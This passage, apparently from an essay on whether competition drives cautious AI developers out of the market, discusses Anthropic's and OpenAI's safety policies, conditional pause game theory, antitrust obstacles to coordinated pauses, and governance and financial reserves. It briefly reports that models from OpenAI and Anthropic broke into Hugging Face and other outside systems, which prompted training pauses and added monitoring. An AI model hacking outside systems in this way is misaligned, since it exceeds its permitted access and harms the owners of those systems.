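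An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai goes further and treats Anthropic's talk of safety as a long-term effort to strengthen its market position. If that is right, much of the company's caution earns back its cost, so competition would not remove it. But the company's success would then be little evidence of whether competition removes restraint that protects only outsiders.

Anthropic's sales show that its caution has not ruined it. Mowshowitz puts its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion. This is hard to compare with OpenAI's revenue because developers can count sales through partners in different ways. If a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use a model and the cloud company keeps $20, the developer could report either $100 or $80.

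Those sales don't show that customers were paying for caution. Anthropic's growth of 45% over three months was slow by its own standards, and Mowshowitz thinks it struggled against OpenAI mainly because of the quality of its models. Customers disliked several of them, while OpenAI's new model, Astra, impressed people. Customers seem to switch quickly to a better product, so a developer whose best model is late may lose customers regardless of its reputation.

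Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations that the company had held back its first version of Claude for about six months, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. The company was unsure the model was safe and did not want to start a race. Amodei thought the decision had "real commercial consequences", since Anthropic might otherwise have had ChatGPT's success.

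If increasing returns had been strong enough, losing that opportunity could have kept Anthropic small permanently. Anthropic's caution put it behind at an important moment, but it caught up and became one of the leading developers in less than four years. The early loss may still have been very large. Nobody knows how much Anthropic would be selling now if it had released Claude first.

### Losing the US government

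Anthropic's clearest commercial penalty came from refusing to let the US government use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using its technology (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The Department of War also declared the company a "supply-chain risk". A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, ruling that the government had retaliated against it, but a divided appeals court upheld the designation in September.

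Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could seriously harm its reputation however the case ended, and could lead other customers to delay purchases or not buy at all. So a government can punish restraint even when ordinary customers would not. This differs from the process Friedman described, because the loss came from a political decision rather than from rivals offering a cheaper or better product.

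Anthropic kept growing despite the dispute. EconoTimes reports revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026. Together with the third-quarter figures, this implies revenue of about $4.8 billion in the first quarter, $11.6 billion in the second and $16.8 billion in the third. Anthropic might have grown even faster with the government's business, but demand elsewhere more than made up for losing it.

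### Critics who doubt that Anthropic held back

Some critics do not consider Anthropic a cautious developer. In September 2026, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow how fast they improve their models. Within weeks, Anthropic was reportedly considering a new release in response to OpenAI. In November, a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab, and more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading. Nolan reports that some researchers who had broken with the company blamed it for pushing the industry closer to recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more capable successors.

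Amodei thinks pausing AI development would be neither feasible nor desirable, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. In his November essay, he writes that the company has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's record is mixed. In his view, it sometimes does the right thing even though it hurts the company in the short term, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has little choice.

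How much the case supports either side therefore depends on how cautious Anthropic is. If the critics are right, it may have prospered because it raced, and its success is no evidence that a cautious developer can survive. If Amodei is right, a developer that repeatedly gave up revenue still reached the front of the industry, though its delays lasted weeks or months and left most of its business running.

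### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Competition could also have made developers less cautious without driving any of them out of the market. Safety policies offer some evidence of this, because companies publish them and keep old versions.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out how the company tests its models for severe risks and what safeguards it requires. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause saying that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce any adjustment publicly, check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism.

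Anthropic made a larger change. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risks acceptable. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, explain that this meant pausing if a model was about to reach a new level of capability before the required safeguards were ready. The commitment applied whatever other companies did.

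Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect in February, replaced that approach. The company now separates what it plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) says of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic aims to follow them only where it can be confident other relevant developers are doing the same. This turns part of an unconditional commitment into something close to a conditional pause.

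Anthropic's stated reason for weakening its commitment closely resembles the selection argument. The company argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace of the field, and the careful ones could no longer study how to make frontier models safe. But it added that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it was acting on what it expected to happen to a cautious developer rather than on a case it had seen. A belief in market selection can therefore make developers less cautious even if the belief is wrong.

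The old commitment may have been weaker than it looked. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone at Anthropic who took significant responsibility for the change, points out that earlier versions had always let the company revise key commitments if other developers did not match them. The author accepts that Anthropic was responsible for giving people a different impression. On this account, the new version makes an existing condition explicit, so the company's willingness to pause changed less than the policy's wording did.

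Written policies are also an imperfect guide to what developers do. In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, and it announced the November delay under the weaker policy. OpenAI also became stricter in 2026 after its own models broke into the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning, a later stage of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. It estimated that its new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models being monitored.

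Anthropic also suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks that summer, after its own models had broken into outside systems. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes the two companies as competing to look attentive to safety without slowing so much that customers left. This was an easier test than a unilateral pause, because a developer loses less ground when a leading rival is also slowing down. If two businesses of equal size both triple each year, and one stops growing for three weeks while the other stops for two, the first ends up only about 2% smaller than the second.

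Competition appears to have weakened the two companies' promises, while accidents made them more careful in practice. Axios expected market pressure to help determine how long the new caution would last. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needed predictable pacing that outsiders could verify, rather than companies deciding case by case when to slow down.

### Moonshot and Safe Superintelligence

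Moonshot, a Chinese developer, removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. A model trained on less of this material should be less useful to hackers.

But few ordinary customers choose a model for its skill at hacking, so the sacrifice probably cost little revenue. This kind of caution is especially valuable to outsiders when anyone can download a model's weights, as they can with Kimi, because the developer can't withdraw copies that people have already downloaded.

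Investors have put billions of dollars into Safe Superintelligence, a developer that sells nothing. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded it in 2024, planning to release no product until it had built a safe superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people. It raised $1 billion that year and about $2 billion more in 2025, at a reported valuation of $32 billion. Because it has no sales, it can delay a release without losing customers.

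Its investors may have put in money because they expected Sutskever's research to produce enormous profits eventually, not to support safety. The amounts were also modest by the standards of frontier AI. The company was worth $32 billion after raising $2 billion, so in principle it could have raised the same sum even if it had been worth 94% less. Anthropic's share offering brought in 27 times as much as those two rounds combined, so the example is weak evidence about whether investors would keep paying for the largest training runs without any revenue.

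### A list made up of survivors

Anthropic, OpenAI, Moonshot and Safe Superintelligence all held something back, and all four are still in business. This would be weak evidence that markets don't weed out cautious developers even if the four companies had been picked in advance. If caution gave each company a 30% chance of failing, independently of the others, all four would survive about 24% of the time. If the chance of failing were 50%, all four would survive about 6% of the time.

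These developers are on the list because they became important enough for journalists to report what they did, not because anyone picked them in advance. A start-up that turned down a profitable but dangerous project and then ran out of money might never have attracted attention, and neither might a team whose caution stopped it from raising money at all. As with Alchian's Parisian coin-tossers, we can learn little from the number of players still in the game without knowing how many started.

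The failures missing from the record make caution look safer than it is, but the record also lacks the evidence needed to show that the market punishes caution. Researchers would have to find that cautious developers fail more often than similar reckless ones. One cautious start-up that closed would not be enough, because many start-ups fail for reasons unrelated to safety.

The survival of these companies rules out an extreme version of the selection argument, in which any developer that gives up revenue for safety soon loses its investors and its place at the frontier. Anthropic lost the US government as a customer, delayed training and warned investors that it might do so again, but still raised $81 billion. A milder version could still be true, because none of the four companies has stopped selling its best models for a year while its rivals continued, the kind of pause most likely to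 ruin a developer.

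## Can a developer be willing to pause without being driven out?

A developer could avoid that danger by pausing only when its rivals pause too. If it can tell what its rivals are doing, it loses much less from this conditional pause than from a unilateral one.

### Pausing only if rivals do

Suppose two developers score 2 each if both race and 3 each if both pause. If only one pauses, it scores 0 and its rival scores 4. A developer's score then depends on its policy and on its rival's:

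| Developer's policy | Against a racer | Against a conditional pauser |
|---|---|---|
| Always race | 2 | 2 |
| Always pause | 0 | 3 |
| Pause if the rival verifiably does | 2 | 3 |

A conditional pauser does as well as a racer would when its rival is a racer, and better than a racer would when its rival is another conditional pauser. If many pairs of developers played this game, conditional pausers would grow faster than racers on average. In a single market with two developers, a conditional pauser would always tie with its rival, so selection would not remove it.

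The condition also changes the rival's incentives. Against a developer that always pauses, the rival scores 4 by racing and 3 by pausing. If the developer pauses conditionally, the rival scores only 2 by racing and still scores 3 by pausing, so even a selfish rival should pause. But if each expects the other to race, both will race, and neither can do better by pausing alone.

Anthropic's 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* comes close to announcing this policy. If developers had systems for checking on each other, the company wrote, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that others at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. This is a prediction rather than a promise, and the checking systems do not exist yet. Anthropic thinks they will be hard to build, because training runs are easier to hide than missile silos and the computers involved have many other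 uses. Developers would also have to agree on what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides.

Suppose a cheat pretends to pause and escapes detection with probability q. Against an honest conditional pauser, the cheat scores 2 + 2q on average and the pauser scores 2 − 2q. If q is 20%, the scores are 2.4 and 1.6, so the honest developer falls behind in a single market. Across many pairs, honest developers do better than cheats only if they make up more than 2q of all developers, or 40% in this case. If cheats escape detection more than half the time, they do better however many honest developers there are. False alarms also lower honest developers' scores. If two honest developers each have a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that the other is racing, their average score drops from 3 to 2.81.

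Even a reliable check on whether a rival has paused can come too late. If two developers of equal size are tripling every year, and one stops growing for three months before discovering that the other never stopped, it ends up 24% smaller than its rival. Pausing for two weeks at a time, and checking before each extension, would limit that gap to about 4%.

To address the problem of verification, Amodei proposes putting outside evaluators inside each company, with access much like an employee's. In his September essay, he committed Anthropic to this without waiting for its rivals, and compared the evaluators to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. The example supports this objection, because a developer that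 cheats and escapes detection 60% of the time averages 3.2 against a conditional pauser, more than the 3 it would get by pausing honestly. A penalty of 1 each time it is caught would lower its average to 2.8.

A conditional pause also tends to preserve the current ranking, so a developer in second place has less to gain from it. If stopping would lock in a position worth only 1.5 to that developer, it would rather race for a payoff of 2. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it down.

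The condition protects a developer partly by making a pause less likely. If each rival independently has a 90% chance of joining, a developer that needs five specific rivals to join will pause 59% of the time, and one that needs ten will pause 35% of the time. If its rivals are all committed to racing, it never pauses, so its willingness to pause survives but doesn't benefit outsiders.

### Rules that bind every rival

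A law can stop developers from racing even if they don't trust each other. If it makes two equal companies pause for six months, both may lose sales, but neither gains on the other.

Anthropic accepts a longer delay when its rivals would share it. The company waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days, according to a Reuters report discussed in Parekh (2026, *AI*). The difference is what one would expect from a company worried about falling behind, though competition may not explain all of it because the voluntary wait is an experiment.

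Amodei's outline for legislation includes the waiting period, along with risk assessments, outside audits and embedded evaluators. In June 2026 he had also proposed letting governments block the release of a dangerous model. *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026) describes the plan as having independent assessors test models trained with more than a set amount of computing power.

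Legal liability also applies to every company within a country's reach. If a developer has to pay for the harm it carelessly causes, it bears some of the costs that would otherwise fall on others, and recklessness becomes less profitable. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that liability is necessary but can't ensure safety by itself. One reason is that a company can't pay more than it has. A developer worth $100 billion that risks causing $1 trillion of damage has no financial reason to worry about the other $900 billion.

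Rules protect a cautious developer only from rivals that have to follow them. Suppose three developers each have a third of the market and double in size every year. If a law stops two of them for six months while the other operates abroad, the one abroad ends up with 41% of the market and the two that stopped have 29% each. This is still better for a cautious developer than pausing alone, which would leave it with 26%.

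Which developers a rule covers depends on what it regulates. A rule about which models companies can sell in the United States also covers Chinese developers' sales there, while a rule about training usually covers only companies that train their models in the country. Amodei wants the United States to seek an agreement with China while keeping its export controls, which slow down Chinese developers that American safety laws don't cover.

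Lawfare, a website about law and security, notes that some AI bills apply only to developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue. That threshold would exempt a company like Safe Superintelligence, which has no sales, however dangerous its research became. A threshold based on computing power would cover it once it trained a large enough model.

### Is it legal to agree to pause?

If governments don't act, developers could try to bind each other by contract. In the United States, such a contract might violate the Sherman Act, the country's main antitrust law, which forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually apply the "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's benefits for competition against its harms. But they treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal per se, without considering the reasons for them. These include agreements between competitors to restrict output, and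 Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that an agreement to stop developing and releasing models looks very much like one.

Safety might not be an acceptable defence even under the rule of reason. An association of engineers once defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this a "frontal assault" on the policy behind the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks courts might be more lenient about catastrophic risks from AI, but a company that guessed wrong could have to pay three times the damages.

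The risk depends on how developers arrange the pause. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, compares four designs from a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett:

| Design | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Developers sign a contract to pause | High |
| Each developer hires the same auditor and pauses when told that any developer's model has failed a test | In between |
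| The law requires a pause | None |

Antitrust law therefore lets a developer pause alone but may punish developers for agreeing to pause together, even though each would lose much less that way. The features that make an agreement reliable, such as inspections and penalties for cheating, would also help a plaintiff prove that it exists.

A conditional pause might not need an agreement. Each developer could announce its own condition and then watch what the others do, and courts have held that companies don't break the law merely by anticipating each other's behaviour. A lawsuit filed in September 2026 could test the limits of that rule. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that four paying AI subscribers allege that the companies agreed to slow down, which would make the subscriptions less valuable. Amodei had published his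 essay on 12 September, and OpenAI's head, SpaceXAI's head and Google DeepMind's co-founder responded favourably the same day. The complaint relies on such public statements, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down by itself. They also don't object to companies asking the government for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

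Congress could remove the antitrust problem by requiring developers to pause when their models reach specified levels of capability, since developers would then be obeying a law rather than conspiring. It could also amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which requires courts to judge joint research by the rule of reason. The act excludes agreements that restrict the supply of a product, so Felstead suggests an exception for safety pauses that are transparent, temporary and open to review.

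The government could clarify how antitrust law applies to a safety pause without Congress. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024, and opened an inquiry into the subject in February 2026. New guidelines could explain when the agencies would apply the rule of reason to a pause. Companies can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which says how it would respond to a particular plan. Neither guidelines nor a letter would stop customers from suing. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, thinks the existing routes leave more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests (*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*).

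AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow down together. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", meaning that the companies wanted to protect themselves from competition (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, also doubted the companies' sincerity (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*), and Hanley and Rao called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026). Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, though several wanted guidance from the agencies.

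This suspicion is reasonable. In the payoff example, both developers score 3 by pausing together and 2 by racing, and two companies that agreed to raise their prices could have the same scores. The companies' gains therefore don't show whether an agreement is a safety pause or a cartel. Someone has to judge whether the danger to outsiders is real and whether the pause lasts longer than necessary, which is a good argument for leaving the decision to a government or an independent auditor.

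### Protection from shareholders

A chief executive who wants to pause when other developers don't also has to keep their job. In an ordinary company, shareholders can elect directors who will replace a manager for giving up profit, or sell their shares to a buyer who will do so.

Anthropic's structure makes both difficult. The company is a public benefit corporation, and two special kinds of share determine who sits on its board. Anthropic told investors that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, elects most of the board. A separate share, held by a company the seven founders run, carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Someone who bought every other voting share would have only 49.9% of those votes and still couldn't choose most of the directors.

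These arrangements protect whatever the people in control want to do. Shareholders would find it just as hard to remove a founder determined to race. The trust could use its majority on the board to replace a chief executive who abandoned caution, but only if the trustees were willing.

Foundations can protect managers in a similar way. A foundation controls the Danish brewer Carlsberg, for example. Since a foundation has no private owners seeking profits for themselves, one might expect its companies to be badly run. In *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance*, Thomsen and Rose (2004) asked whether companies need owners at all. But comparing average profits can't settle the matter for AI, because a company that would give up a year's sales in an emergency may look ordinary until one comes.

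The cost of frontier AI can also make it hard for a foundation to keep control. Suppose a foundation owns 60% of a developer worth $100 billion, and the developer sells $60 billion of new shares. If every share carries one vote, the foundation's stake drops to 37.5% and it loses its majority. The Anthropic founders' 50.1% does not shrink when the company issues more shares, but investors can still refuse to buy them if they dislike what the founders are doing.

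Voting rights also don't stop customers from leaving. If 40% of them leave during a pause, the developer loses their money no matter how its shareholders' votes are distributed. Staff can leave too. In November 2023 the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Most employees threatened to go to Microsoft, and he was back within a week. The dispute was not about a pause, but it showed that a board with full legal control can have very little power if the staff won't accept its decision.

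### Paying for a pause

Dutta and Radner's long-lived firms survive because they keep large reserves, and a developer could use reserves to pay for a pause as well. Let C be its cash, F the yearly spending it can't cancel and R the yearly revenue it still receives. If F is larger than R, the developer can last

C/(F − R)

years before it runs out of money.

After its share offering, Anthropic had about $212 billion to set against its $800 billion of commitments for computing power, and its sales were running at $67 billion a year. The table shows how long its money would last if the payments for computing power were spread evenly over five or ten years and it had no other costs:

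| Sales kept during the pause | Payments over five years | Payments over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| All | 27 months | More than 16 years |
| Half | 20 months | 55 months |
| None | 16 months | 32 months |

Salaries and other costs would shorten these periods, but Anthropic could probably still afford a pause of several months, especially if it kept selling its existing models.

Spending commitments make a pause much more expensive. A developer that rents computers by the month can stop renting when it stops training. A developer that has committed to paying for several years has to leave the computers idle or find someone else to use them, and the most likely customers for that much computing power are its rivals.

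A developer earning high rents could rebuild its reserves more easily after a pause. But Karpf describes Anthropic as "scraping together" two profitable quarters in a row by September 2026, so nearly all its cash must have come from investors. If Anthropic spent that cash on a pause, it would have to persuade investors to provide more.

Reserves can keep a developer from going bankrupt during a pause without keeping it at the frontier. If AI businesses triple in size every year, a developer that lives on its reserves for two years would end up a ninth the size of a rival that started out equally large, and it might not have enough money to train another frontier model.
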